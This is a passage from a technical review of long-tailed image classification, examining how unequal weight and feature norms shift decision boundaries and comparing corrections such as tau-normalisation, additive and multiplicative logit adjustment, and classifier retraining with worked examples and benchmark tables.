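The second stage acts as an implicit logit adjustment in favour of rare classes. Strong weight decay keeps the classifier's weights small, so the network gives each of the K classes a probability of roughly 1/K. The class-balanced loss gives each class the same total influence. If the class means average to zero, the loss then pulls w_k towards the mean training feature h̄_k with a strength proportional to the length of that mean. Training stops changing w_k when this pull equals the shrinkage λw_k from weight decay, which gives

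w_k ≈ (N̄/(λN)) h̄_k

Here N is the number of training examples and N̄ is the harmonic mean of the class sizes. The factor in brackets is the same for every class, so a class with a longer mean feature gets a longer weight vector. In these networks, first-stage weight decay had already given rare classes longer mean features on training images, and the second stage passes that difference on to the classifier. Rare classes can therefore get longer weight vectors under SGD too, not only under Adam.

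An experiment by Hasegawa and Sato supports this account. They skipped the second stage and instead rescaled the weight vectors of the first-stage network to favour rare classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT rose from 46.0% to 50.8%, compared with 50.6% for their own run of weight balancing. Accuracy on few-shot classes was 29.5% with rescaling and 25.6% with weight balancing.

The approximation requires many classes or a large imbalance ratio. On CIFAR-10-LT, which has ten classes, the second stage didn't give rare classes longer weight vectors, although their training features were longer. Sharma and colleagues still report a gain there at R = 100, from 78.6% with tuned weight decay to 82.9% with full weight balancing. Longer rare-class vectors probably don't explain that gain, and changes in the vectors' directions may matter more.

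### Can norms reveal class frequency?

For a classifier trained with momentum SGD and ordinary cross-entropy, the order of the weight norms is a reasonable guide to which classes were common. The gaps between norms don't reliably show how common each class was, because they also depend on training time, regularisation and the angles between features.

For a downloaded model with an unknown training history, even the order of the norms is an unreliable guide to the order of the class sizes. Long vectors could belong to common classes after SGD, or to rare ones after Adam or a balanced second stage. Nearly equal norms could mean balanced data or a successful correction of imbalanced data. If the original training labels aren't available to count, estimating class sizes from norms would first require training a similar network with the same recipe on data with known class sizes.

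## How do unequal norms move the decision boundary?

A short weight vector causes an error only if it changes which class has the largest logit. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of features that give both classes the same logit. Without biases, this means

‖w_i‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_i = ‖w_j‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_j

The feature's length appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

‖w_i‖ cos θ_i = ‖w_j‖ cos θ_j

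As Kim and Kim point out, the longer weight vector must have the smaller cosine at the boundary, so it makes the wider angle with the boundary. The same condition can be written as (w_i − w_j)·h = 0, which defines a hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w_i − w_j. Guo and Zhang (2017) gave an early description of this geometry in *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes*. Shortening w_i moves the hyperplane towards class i and leaves that class less of the feature space.

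### How far the boundary moves

Suppose a common class has the weight vector w_1 = (2, 0) and a rare class has w_2 = (0, 1). The logits of a feature (h_1, h_2) are 2h_1 and h_2, so the boundary is the line h_2 = 2h_1. It lies about 63 degrees from the longer vector and 27 degrees from the shorter one. If the features have no negative entries, as after a ReLU, the common class gets 70% of the available directions. With equal lengths, each class would get half.

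The shift also depends on the angle φ between the two weight vectors. If the first is r times as long as the second, the boundary's angle from the longer vector, in the plane that contains both, satisfies tan θ_1 = (r − cos φ)/sin φ. For r = 2 this gives:

| Angle between weight vectors | Boundary's angle from the longer vector | Boundary's angle from the shorter vector |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 90° | 90° |
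| 120° | 71° | 49° |
| 90° | 63° | 27° |
| 60° | 60° | 0° |
| 45° | 61° | 16° on the far side |

Suppose the common class's weight vector is twice as long as the rare class's. If the vectors point in opposite directions, their lengths don't affect the boundary. At 60 degrees, the boundary runs along the rare class's vector. At 45 degrees, it lies beyond that vector, so the classifier assigns even a feature that points along the rare class's vector to the common class. The same ratio of norms can therefore be harmless when two classes are very different but cause many errors when they are similar.

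Guo and Zhang tested the idea on a classifier trained to recognise 21,000 people. For 20,000 of them, the training set had 50 to 100 photographs each. For the other 1,000, it had a single photograph each, repeated 100 times. Despite the repetition, the weight vectors for the people with one photograph were much shorter. At a confidence threshold where 99% of accepted predictions were correct, the network recognised 26.1% of those people's test images. Adding a loss term that raised the average squared norm of their weight vectors to that of the others increased this to 77.5%.

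The improvement is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary shift, because the extractor was also learning and longer weight vectors raise confidence, which helps correct predictions pass the threshold. A different loss term, which pulled all the norms towards a common value, reached only 32.6%, no better than penalising long weight vectors.

### Feature length and logit length

As the first invented example showed, a feature's length never changes the predicted class when there are no biases. *MagFace* (2021), a paper on face recognition, makes the same point. Lengthening a feature moves it along a ray from the origin, and a boundary through the origin never crosses that ray.

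A short logit vector cannot cause an error either. This is true with or without biases, because scaling the whole vector scales them too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 keeps the predicted class the same and never lowers its probability.

Feature length does affect the loss and the margin. The next table shows the effect of rescaling the feature from that example, which had logits of 3, 1 and 2 for classes A, B and C.

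| Feature length | Prediction | Probability of A | Loss if A is correct | Loss if C is correct | Margin if A is correct | Margin if C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | A | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | A | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | A | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 2 | −2 |

The margin grows or shrinks with the feature's length but never changes sign. So a rare class could have smaller margins than a common class just because its features are shorter, without having more errors.

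The table also shows why training tends to lengthen features and logits. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) notes that a longer feature always lowers the loss of a correctly classified example if all the directions stay fixed. Wei and colleagues trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 and found that the mean logit norm grew throughout training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. When they trained a network on logits rescaled to a constant length, accuracy stayed about the same, but confidence separated the two kinds of image much better. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of house-number images accepted fell from 50.3% to 8.0%.

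A short feature can still be a sign of a difficult input. In face recognition, *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning* (2020) found that lower-quality images tend to have shorter features. Blur in a photograph might therefore cause both a short feature and a misclassification.

### When does feature length change the prediction?

With biases, a feature's length can change the predicted class, because the decision boundary need not pass through the origin. Suppose the head class has w_1 = (1, 0) and a bias of 1, and the tail class has w_2 = (0, 1) and no bias. The feature s(0.2, 1) is about 11 degrees from the tail class's weight vector. Its logits are 0.2s + 1 for the head class and s for the tail class, so the classifier predicts the tail class only if s exceeds 1.25. For smaller s, it predicts the head class despite the feature's direction. As any feature shrinks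 towards zero, the classifier eventually predicts the class with the largest bias.

This would explain some long-tailed errors if common classes had large biases and rare test images had short features. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) provides theoretical support for the first condition. It derives an approximate solution for a linear classifier in which larger classes get larger biases if all the class means are equally long. But the effect seems to be small in trained networks, as Kang and colleagues reported, and Guo and Zhang removed the biases without losing performance.

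Biases can also compensate for unequal weight norms, but only at one feature length. With the weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), a bias of 1 for the rare class makes the feature (1, 1) a tie, as it would be with equal norms. But (2, 2) still goes to the common class, with logits of 4 and 3, while (0.5, 0.5) goes to the rare class, with logits of 1 and 1.5. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, argue that attackers can therefore change a prediction by changing the feature's length. When they made small, deliberate changes to images, the features typically lengthened more in successful attacks than in failed ones. This fits their argument but doesn't establish it, because the attacks also change the features' directions.

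With noise, a feature's length affects the error rate even without biases. For a given direction, a feature's distance from the boundary is proportional to its length, so noise of a fixed size is more likely to push a short feature across. For example, if the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), there are no biases, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shifts each coordinate of the feature s(0.2, 1), the classifier chooses the wrong class 29% of the time for s = 0.5, 13% for s = 1 and 1% for s = 2. If the noise grew in proportion to the feature, the error rate would be the same at every length, so length predicts errors only relative to how much the features scatter.

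### Halfway between the training examples

The boundary between a head class and a tail class can be closer to the tail class's weight vector and still be equally far from both classes' training features. In the SELI solution for ten classes at R = 100, head weight vectors are 2.4 times as long as tail ones, but every training example's logit for its own class exceeds its logit for any other class by 1. A feature's distance from the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖, so the head and tail training features are the same distance from the boundary between them.

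Cross-entropy tends towards this kind of boundary more generally. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the largest-margin solution, which for two classes places the boundary halfway between the closest training examples on each side.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) show in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* why this midpoint can fail on new data. In their model, the two classes have different means but the same random scatter, and the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. With so many dimensions, the classifier can use accidental details of individual training examples to push them onto the correct side. It can easily do this for much of the rare class, which has few examples. The rare class's training examples therefore appear well separated from the other class, while its test examples lie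 much closer to the boundary.

In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 15% of them from the rare class, more than half of the rare class's training examples ended up exactly at the minimum margin. The same pile-up occurred in linear classifiers trained on features that pretrained networks extracted from images and film reviews.

On test data, the model's logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for each class. Suppose the curves' centres are 1.2 either side of zero, and a bias then shifts both by 0.8 towards the common class. The error rate is then 34% for the rare class and 2% for the common one, compared with 11.5% for both without the bias. The bias doesn't change the direction of the weight vector, so the difference comes entirely from the position of the boundary.

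How much the boundary's position matters depends on how well separated the classes are. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under extreme imbalance, both error rates approach zero at the ordinary midpoint if the separation is strong enough. At moderate separation, the rare class's error approaches 100% at the midpoint but approaches zero with a suitably shifted boundary. At low separation, shifting the boundary by any amount does not help.

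The experiments in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this account. Small networks trained on 30 two-class tabular datasets fitted the training examples of both classes almost perfectly but were usually less accurate on the rare class at test time. One exception was a dataset of network attacks with an imbalance ratio of 110 but very well separated classes, where test accuracy was high for both.

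Mor and Carmon identify noise in rare classes' weight vectors as another problem, separate from the boundary's position. A linear classifier's weight vector is a weighted sum of training features from all classes, and in their model each feature is a class mean plus random noise. Few of these features contain a rare class's own mean, so noise from common-class examples dominates its weight vector. Lengthening that vector would enlarge the useful part and the noise by the same factor.

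### Should the boundary lie closer to the common class?

Several researchers have concluded that rare classes need more than an equal share of the space. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, derive a rule for two classes from an upper bound on the test error. Let γ_1 and γ_2 be the distances from the boundary to the nearest training examples of each class. On a balanced test, the bound is roughly proportional to

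1/(γ_1√n_1) + 1/(γ_2√n_2)

Changing the bias moves the boundary without changing γ_1 + γ_2. The bound is smallest when each class's margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), so at R = 100 the rare class should have 3.2 times the margin of the common one. If the error falls faster with more data, as it sometimes does, the exponent becomes −1/3 and the ratio rises to 4.6.

Lyu and colleagues agree on the direction but recommend a larger shift. In their model, the best ratio is very roughly √(1/π), where π is the rare class's share of the data, or about 10 at R = 100. Neither number is a reliable setting for a real network, because the first comes from minimising a bound and the second from idealised data.

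Differences in scatter give another reason to move the boundary. Kim and Kim found that rare classes' test features spread more widely, and they proposed moving the boundary towards the common classes. Dang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Inverse Weight-Balancing for Deep Long-Tailed Learning*. They argue that equal weight norms correct only the classifier and leave the imbalance in the feature extractor, which scatters rare-class features, uncorrected. They conclude that rare classes should have longer weight vectors than common ones. Their method freezes the extractor and retrains the classifier with a penalty that favours longer weight vectors for rarer classes.

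Their evidence for the scatter is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features in two dimensions. These plots don't reliably preserve spread, so Kim and Kim's direct measurements are better evidence.

A small calculation shows the benefit and the limit of reversing the norms. Suppose head features centre on (1, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, and tail features centre on (0, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each class's weight vector points at its centre, and there are no biases.

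| Head weight length ÷ tail weight length | Head error (%) | Tail error (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 22.8 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Equalising the norms removes most of the avoidable error. Making the tail vector somewhat longer helps a little more, but making it twice as long is worse than equal norms. The best ratio also depends on how common each class is in the test data. If head inputs were 100 times as common as tail inputs, the overall error would be 0.4% for the first row and 1.0% for the second, so the short tail vector would be the better choice.

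Wu and colleagues have evidence that equal norms aren't always enough to place the boundary well. They trained a classifier that fixes the lengths of the features and weight vectors on deliberately perturbed images from CIFAR-10-LT at R = 50. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 63.5%. Using a class-specific bias to shift the boundary towards the common classes after training raised this to 76.0%, although the norms were already nearly equal. Favouring rare classes therefore doesn't require longer weight vectors.

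Supporters of equal norms and of reversed norms also disagree less than it seems. Dang, Yang and colleagues criticise Alshammari and colleagues for balancing the norms, but Alshammari's group also warns that forcing every weight vector to length 1 could prevent the network from learning a better classifier. The group's own method leaves rare classes with slightly longer vectors on CIFAR-100-LT.

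## What do weight rescaling and logit adjustment correct?

The simplest corrections for long-tailed errors change only how the classifier scores a feature, and they rest on two rival diagnoses. One is that the weight vectors have unequal lengths, which weight rescaling corrects. The other is that the network has learned how common each class was in training, so logit adjustment removes those frequencies from the logits.

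### Rescaling the weight vectors

Kang and colleagues compare several ways to correct the linear layer while the feature extractor stays frozen. The simplest, τ-normalisation, needs no further training. It replaces each weight vector with

w_k / ‖w_k‖^τ

With τ = 0 nothing changes, and with τ = 1 every weight vector has length 1. Values in between shrink the differences in length. If a common class's vector has length 2 and a rare class's has length 0.5, τ = 0.5 reduces the ratio of their lengths from 4 to 2.

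Learnable weight scaling also keeps the direction of each vector, but it learns a separate multiplier for every class from class-balanced samples. Classifier retraining, the second training stage described earlier, learns new directions as well as new lengths. These are the accuracies of a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT, in per cent:

| Classifier | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
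| Original | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| τ-normalisation (τ = 0.7) | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Classifier retraining | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |

All three methods more than triple few-shot accuracy but lower many-shot accuracy by four to seven points. Learnable weight scaling does slightly better overall than retraining, even though it can change only the lengths of the weight vectors. So on this dataset, changing their directions as well brings no further gain, which is probably the best evidence that unequal lengths cause the errors. It doesn't show that they do, however, because a separate multiplier for each class could compensate for a bias towards common classes whatever its source.

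The best lengths are also unequal. Kang and colleagues preferred a τ of 0.7 on ImageNet-LT, 0.8 on Places-LT (scene photographs in 365 classes) and only 0.3 on iNaturalist. When Menon and colleagues made all the weight vectors the same length on iNaturalist, the error rose from 38.66% to 48.05%. If unequal lengths were themselves the problem, equalizing them should not raise the error this much.

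τ-normalisation is also ineffective after training with Adam, which can give rare classes the longer vectors.

### Subtracting the class frequencies

The second diagnosis starts from the rule given earlier for a balanced test, which is to predict the class under which the input x is most likely. Let π_k be the share of training examples that belong to class k. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|k) = p(k|x) p(x) / π_k

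Since p(x) is the same for every class, the rule picks the class with the largest p(k|x)/π_k. A network trained with cross-entropy estimates p(k|x) as exp(z_k) divided by a sum that all classes share. Taking logarithms, the network should therefore predict the class with the largest

z_k − log π_k

This is additive logit adjustment. At R = 100, it raises the logit of the smallest class by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to that of the largest. The correction is equivalent to changing the biases, so it leaves every weight norm unchanged.

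Menon and colleagues also scale the correction by a strength s, so the corrected logit is z_k − s log π_k. The strength compensates for overconfidence. If all the logits are twice as large as they should be, halving them and then subtracting log π_k gives the same ranking as subtracting 2 log π_k from the original logits.

The derivation assumes that class frequencies may change between training and testing, but that the images within each class look the same. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that fine-tuning a whole pretrained model can undermine this assumption for tail classes, because their training features become tightly clustered while their test features stay scattered. The images still come from the same distribution, but the probabilities the network learned from the training features no longer suit the test features, and subtracting the class frequencies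 can't correct this mismatch.

### Correcting during training

The same correction can go into the loss. For an example of class y, Menon and colleagues' logit-adjusted loss with s = 1 is

−log [π_y exp(z_y) / Σ_j π_j exp(z_j)]

At test time, the network predicts from z_k alone. The factors π_j supply the class frequencies during training, so the logits don't have to encode them. For a tail example, a head class 100 times as common as the tail class gets 100 times the weight in the sum, so the tail class's logit must be 4.6 higher than under ordinary cross-entropy to offset that extra weight.

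Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) derive the same loss in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* and call it balanced softmax. ARB-Loss, which Xie and colleagues designed to balance attraction and repulsion, weights the softmax in the same way, so arguments about gradients and about probabilities lead to the same formula.

On CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, balanced softmax raised accuracy from 77.4% to 83.1%, and on CIFAR-100-LT from 45.3% to 50.3%. At R = 10 the gains were only about one point. Ren and colleagues also tried a weaker correction, which they derived from a bound on the test error, that replaces each class size with its fourth root. It reached only 78.4% and 46.4% at R = 100.

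Correcting twice can lower accuracy. Ren and colleagues calculate that balanced softmax combined with class-balanced sampling can weight classes by about 1/n² instead of 1/n near the end of training. With the extractor frozen, adding balanced sampling lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100 from 50.4% to 47.4%, but raised it on CIFAR-10-LT from 83.7% to 84.8%.

### One input, two corrections

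Suppose classes A, B and C have 1,000, 100 and 10 training images, and their weight vectors in a classifier without biases have lengths 1, 0.7 and 0.5. An input with a feature vector of length 5 gets logits of 4, 3 and 1, so the uncorrected classifier predicts A.

Full normalisation (τ = 1) divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector. This gives 4, 4.3 and 2 for A, B and C, so the model predicts B. Additive adjustment leaves A's logit unchanged and adds log 10 to B's and log 100 to C's. This gives 4, 5.3 and 5.6, so the model predicts C.

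The next table repeats the calculation for features that point in the same direction but have different lengths.

| Feature length | Original logits (A, B, C) | Normalised logits | Prediction | Additively adjusted logits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 2.1, 1 | B | 2, 3.8, 5.1 | C |
| 5 | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 4.3, 2 | B | 4, 5.3, 5.6 | C |
| 10 | 8, 6, 2 | 8, 8.6, 4 | B | 8, 8.3, 6.6 | B |
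| 20 | 16, 12, 4 | 16, 17.1, 8 | B | 16, 14.3, 8.6 | A |

The differences between the original logits grow with the length of the feature, but the additive shift stays the same size, so it can change the prediction for a short feature but not for a long one pointing the same way. A multiplicative factor changes each logit by an amount that also grows with feature length, so its effect on the prediction is the same at every length. The additive correction moves the decision boundary parallel to itself, while the multiplicative one rotates it about the origin.

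The additive correction should depend on the feature's length only if that length doesn't reflect evidence in the image. At length 20, the network gives A a probability e⁴, or about 55, times that of B. A is only ten times as common, so if the probabilities are accurate, the image itself favours A, and the correction should leave A ahead. If the feature is long for some unrelated reason, the network is overconfident and the shift is too small.

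### The case against rescaling

Menon and colleagues object that weight normalisation is not Fisher consistent for balanced error, meaning that it isn't guaranteed to give the lowest possible balanced error even when the network has learned the true probabilities from unlimited data. Dividing the logits by powers of π_k instead of the norms doesn't fix this. Additive adjustment is Fisher consistent by construction.

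If a rare class has a logit of −1 and another class has a positive logit, no positive multiplier on the rare class's logit can make it win, but a large enough additive shift can. Multiplying by 10, for example, lowers the logit to −10.

Adding the same constant to every logit can also change the prediction after rescaling, even though it doesn't change the cross-entropy loss. In the example, adding 10 gives logits of 14, 13 and 11, with the same softmax probabilities as before. But dividing by 1, 0.7 and 0.5 now gives 14, 18.6 and 22, so the rescaled prediction changes from B to C.

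Menon and colleagues tested the argument on two overlapping clouds of points, with 5% of the 10,000 training examples in the rare class. Additive adjustment with a suitable strength came close to the lowest possible balanced error, while normalisation made the error worse at any strength. Their results on images favour additive adjustment less clearly. The table gives balanced error in per cent.

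| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Normalisation, τ = 1 | 24.02 | 58.89 | 52.00 | 48.05 |
| Normalisation, best τ | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Additive, s = 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Additive, best s | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Logit-adjusted loss, s = 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

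With both methods at their best settings, additive adjustment after training is 2.4 points better than normalisation on CIFAR-10-LT. The two are within a point of each other on the other three datasets, with normalisation slightly ahead on ImageNet-LT. Menon and colleagues write that even untuned additive adjustment generally beats the best normalisation, but in this table the untuned version does so on only two of the four datasets.

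Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, so it doesn't show which method works best on a real dataset. Menon and colleagues also combined their loss with the margins of Cao and colleagues, a combination they call heuristic. This lowered the error to 31.56% on iNaturalist but raised it to 51.25% on ImageNet-LT.

After training with momentum SGD, the weight norms increase with class frequency, so dividing by the norm also roughly corrects for frequency. The similar results therefore don't show which diagnosis is right either.

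### A geometric argument for multiplying

Hasegawa and Sato (2025), in *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment*, defend the multiplicative approach. They study Kim and Kim's version, which multiplies the logit of class k by n_k^(−γ), where n_k is the class size. With γ = 0.5 and R = 100, the smallest class's logit grows tenfold relative to the largest class's. Their earlier work had shown that the second stage of weight balancing acts as a multiplicative adjustment, and they wanted to know why such a crude rule works.

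Their theory assumes complete neural collapse on the training data, with the symmetric arrangement found with balanced classes, while test features still scatter around their class means. Hasegawa and Sato prove an upper limit on the probability that a test feature of class k lies more than an angle θ from its class mean. Apart from slowly changing logarithmic terms, this limit is proportional to

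1 / (θ ‖h̄_k‖ √n_k)

where h̄_k is the class's mean training feature. A rare class needs a wider angle for the same guarantee, so the boundary should lie closer to the common class.

For each pair of classes, they divide the angle between the two weight vectors in proportion to 1/(‖h̄_k‖√n_k). With many classes, the weight vectors are almost at right angles. At R = 100, with equally long mean features, the boundary is then about 8 degrees from the common class's vector and 82 degrees from the rare one's. Setting a separate boundary for every pair is cumbersome, but multiplying each logit by 1/(‖h̄_k‖√n_k) approximates all the boundaries at once. In this example, it puts the boundary about 6 degrees from the common class's vector. If the mean features are equally long, this is multiplicative adjustment with γ = 0.5.

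Hasegawa and Sato mistakenly present their chosen angles as maximising the combined guarantee for the two classes, when these angles only make the two guarantees equal. Minimising the sum of two error limits of the form a/θ_1 + b/θ_2, with θ_1 + θ_2 fixed, requires θ_1/θ_2 = √(a/b). Since a and b are proportional to 1/√n, the angles should be inversely proportional to the fourth root of class size, which at R = 100 puts the boundary 22 degrees from the common class's vector. Without the logarithmic terms, the published angles give the same combined guarantee as a boundary halfway between the two vectors. The theory still supports moving the boundary towards the common class, and the approximation by multiplication still works, but the exponent should be about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

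Hasegawa and Sato argue that additive adjustment conflicts with this picture because the angle of its boundary changes with feature length. This objection is fair if only a feature's direction carries information about its class. As the worked example showed, it is less convincing if longer features reflect stronger evidence.

They fixed the weight vectors in the symmetric arrangement and penalised long features to bring training closer to the assumptions. They chose the tuned settings on separate validation images. Besides the image datasets, they used Helena, a tabular dataset with 100 classes and an imbalance ratio of about 40. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

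| Dataset | No correction | Additive, tuned | Multiplicative, γ = 0.5 | Multiplicative, tuned | Tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 76.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-LT | 49.1 | 52.6 | 43.2 | 52.6 | 0.20 |
| Helena | 25.2 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 0.48 |

Multiplicative adjustment is clearly better on CIFAR-100-LT, where it also did better with a different network and at R = 200. The two methods tie on the other datasets. On ImageNet-LT, γ = 0.5 overcorrects so much that overall accuracy is six points lower than the uncorrected network's, with 52.3% accuracy on few-shot classes and 38.9% on many-shot classes.

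The best exponents range from 0.20 to 0.78, so neither 0.5 nor 0.25 is a safe default. The CIFAR-10-LT value is especially uncertain because it varied widely between runs. Hasegawa and Sato suggest that a network needs a smaller exponent when it hasn't fully fitted its training data. Training accuracy was 100% on both CIFAR datasets but 86.6% on ImageNet-LT and 42.1% on Helena. Their suggestion is consistent with the low exponent for ImageNet-LT but not with the higher one for Helena, which had much lower training accuracy.

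The uncorrected network on CIFAR-100-LT is the most informative row for the norm explanation. Its weight norms were equal and, as in their 2023 experiment, a large gap remained between accuracy on many-shot classes (77.9%) and few-shot classes (15.3%), so unequal norms can't have caused it. The multiplicative correction then reduced the gap by making the effective weight vectors longer for rare classes.

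### Which frequencies has the network absorbed?

Additive adjustment subtracts the class frequencies in the training data, but a network may have learned somewhat different ones. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, estimate what it has learned by averaging its predicted probabilities over the training set:

π̂_k = (1/N) Σ_i p_k,i

They then subtract a tuned multiple of log π̂_k, instead of log π_k, from each logit. If a class makes up 1% of the data but gets an average probability of only 0.7%, subtracting the full log π̂_k raises its logit by log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, more than subtracting the full log π_k would.

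On CIFAR-100-LT at R = 200, Bhat and colleagues found that the average predicted probability was higher than the class frequency for head classes and lower for the other classes. They attribute this to networks overfitting head classes and underfitting tail classes. On training images, only the underfitting can produce such a gap, because a network that assigned every image to its correct class with certainty would reproduce the class frequencies. Any network at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss would also reproduce them if it has biases without weight decay, because the gradient for b_k is zero only when the probabilities of class k add up to n_k over the training images.

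These are the accuracies of a ResNet-32 with each correction, in per cent:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Data frequencies removed | Learned frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, R = 100 | 82.31 | 83.82 | 84.14 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, R = 200 | 77.02 | 78.29 | 79.43 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, R = 100 | 47.58 | 52.93 | 53.42 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, R = 200 | 43.39 | 48.68 | 49.61 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, the ordinary class frequencies already provide most of the gain. The learned frequencies matter more on CIFAR-10-LT at R = 200, where they nearly double a small improvement.

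Bhat and colleagues prove that their correction is optimal in the weak sense that it makes the average predicted probabilities on the test set match the test set's class frequencies. On a balanced test set, a classifier that gave every class the same probability on every image would also meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a low error.

The method is more distinctive for networks that are already partly corrected. Bhat and colleagues found that networks trained with balanced softmax still favoured head classes slightly. Subtracting the data frequencies from such a network on ImageNet-LT lowered its accuracy, because this corrects for them twice. Subtracting the remaining bias, which they estimated from both training and validation images, raised accuracy from 53.82% to 54.67%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10-LT at R = 200, from 80.75% to 85.77%.

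They also applied it to classifiers already corrected by Kang and colleagues' methods. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 71.22% to 72.55% after classifier retraining and from 72.04% to 72.98% after learnable weight scaling. On ImageNet-LT, the gain after classifier retraining was only half a percentage point. Rescaling or retraining the weight vectors had therefore removed most, but not all, of the bias that a shift in the logits can correct.

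## How much error remains after the classifier is corrected?

Even a classifier with well-chosen weights makes errors when the features of two classes overlap. Kim and Kim changed a trained network's classifier but not its feature extractor, which gives a rough estimate of how much error comes from each.

### Dividing the error

They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT with plain cross-entropy, then multiplied each weight vector once by (n_1/n_k)^γ, where n_1 is the size of the largest class. Separately, they retrained the linear layer on the labelled test images and measured its error on those images. The table gives the test errors in per cent, with the error of a network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 for comparison.

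| | R = 100 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 29.71 | 13.26 |
| Same features, rescaled weights | 21.36 | 11.86 |
| Same features, classifier fitted to the test set | 17.75 | 9.94 |
| Network trained on the full balanced data | 6.83 | 6.83 |

At R = 100, the original network's error is 22.88 points higher than the balanced network's. Rescaling removes 8.35 of those points (36%), and fitting the classifier to the test set removes another 3.61 (16%). The remaining 10.92 points (48%) presumably come from the features. At R = 10, the three shares are 22%, 30% and 48%, so about half of the excess error remains at both ratios.

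On CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100, rescaling lowers the error from 60.38% to 55.65%. The balanced network's error is 29.69%, so rescaling removes only 15% of the excess. Kim and Kim found that the choice of γ matters more on this dataset, where a small value lowers the error and a larger one raises it. They suggest this is because its 100 classes are more alike, which leaves less room to move the boundaries.

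These shares are approximate. The test-fitted classifier's error is biased downwards because it was fitted to the test labels, although a standard ResNet-32 has just 64 features, so the layer has few weights with which to memorise 10,000 test images. Kim and Kim call this error a lower bound for the given features, but that isn't strictly true, because cross-entropy training minimises the loss rather than the number of mistakes. In another network, whose weight vectors they had kept at equal length throughout training, the test-fitted classifier had an error of 10.92% at R = 10, higher than the 10.71% from simple rescaling.

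The balanced network also had more training images, so part of its advantage comes from more data rather than from balance. A balanced training set of 12,406 images, the same size as the long-tailed one, would be a fairer comparison.

The share due to unequal norms alone is probably well below 36%. The rescaling by a power of n_1/n_k that produced this figure doesn't make the norms equal, and with a large enough γ the rarest class ends up with the longest vector. When Menon and colleagues made all the norms equal on CIFAR-10-LT, the error fell by 3.1 points, compared with 5.7 for their best partial normalisation.

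Changing the classifier during training also changes the features. At R = 100, the network with equal-length weight vectors had a lower error than the original after rescaling (20.17% against 21.36%), but a higher error when the classifiers were fitted to the test data (18.65% against 17.75%). Its features suited the rescaled classifier better, even though the best classifier could separate the classes slightly less well with them.

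### What is wrong with the features?

Kim and Kim scaled every feature to length 1, then compared each class's training features with its test features. For the rarest class, the centres of the two groups were nearly 40 degrees apart, out of a maximum of 90 set by the final ReLU. The angle was much smaller for common classes.

Rare classes also formed the tightest feature clusters among training images but the loosest among test images. The network had learned to map a rare class's few training images to almost the same place, but this did not carry over to new images of that class. Kim and Kim had removed the differences in feature length, so short features cannot explain these failures of direction and spread.

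*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) compares the training and test features of each class, and attributes the poor generalisation of rare classes to memorisation.

A simplified case shows how such features interact with the weight norms. Suppose the weight vectors of a head class and a tail class are at right angles, and the tail class's test features are centred 40 degrees from its own vector, directly towards the head vector. With equal norms, the boundary is at 45 degrees, so the centre is only 5 degrees inside the correct region. If the head vector is more than 1.2 times as long as the tail vector, even the centre is misclassified.

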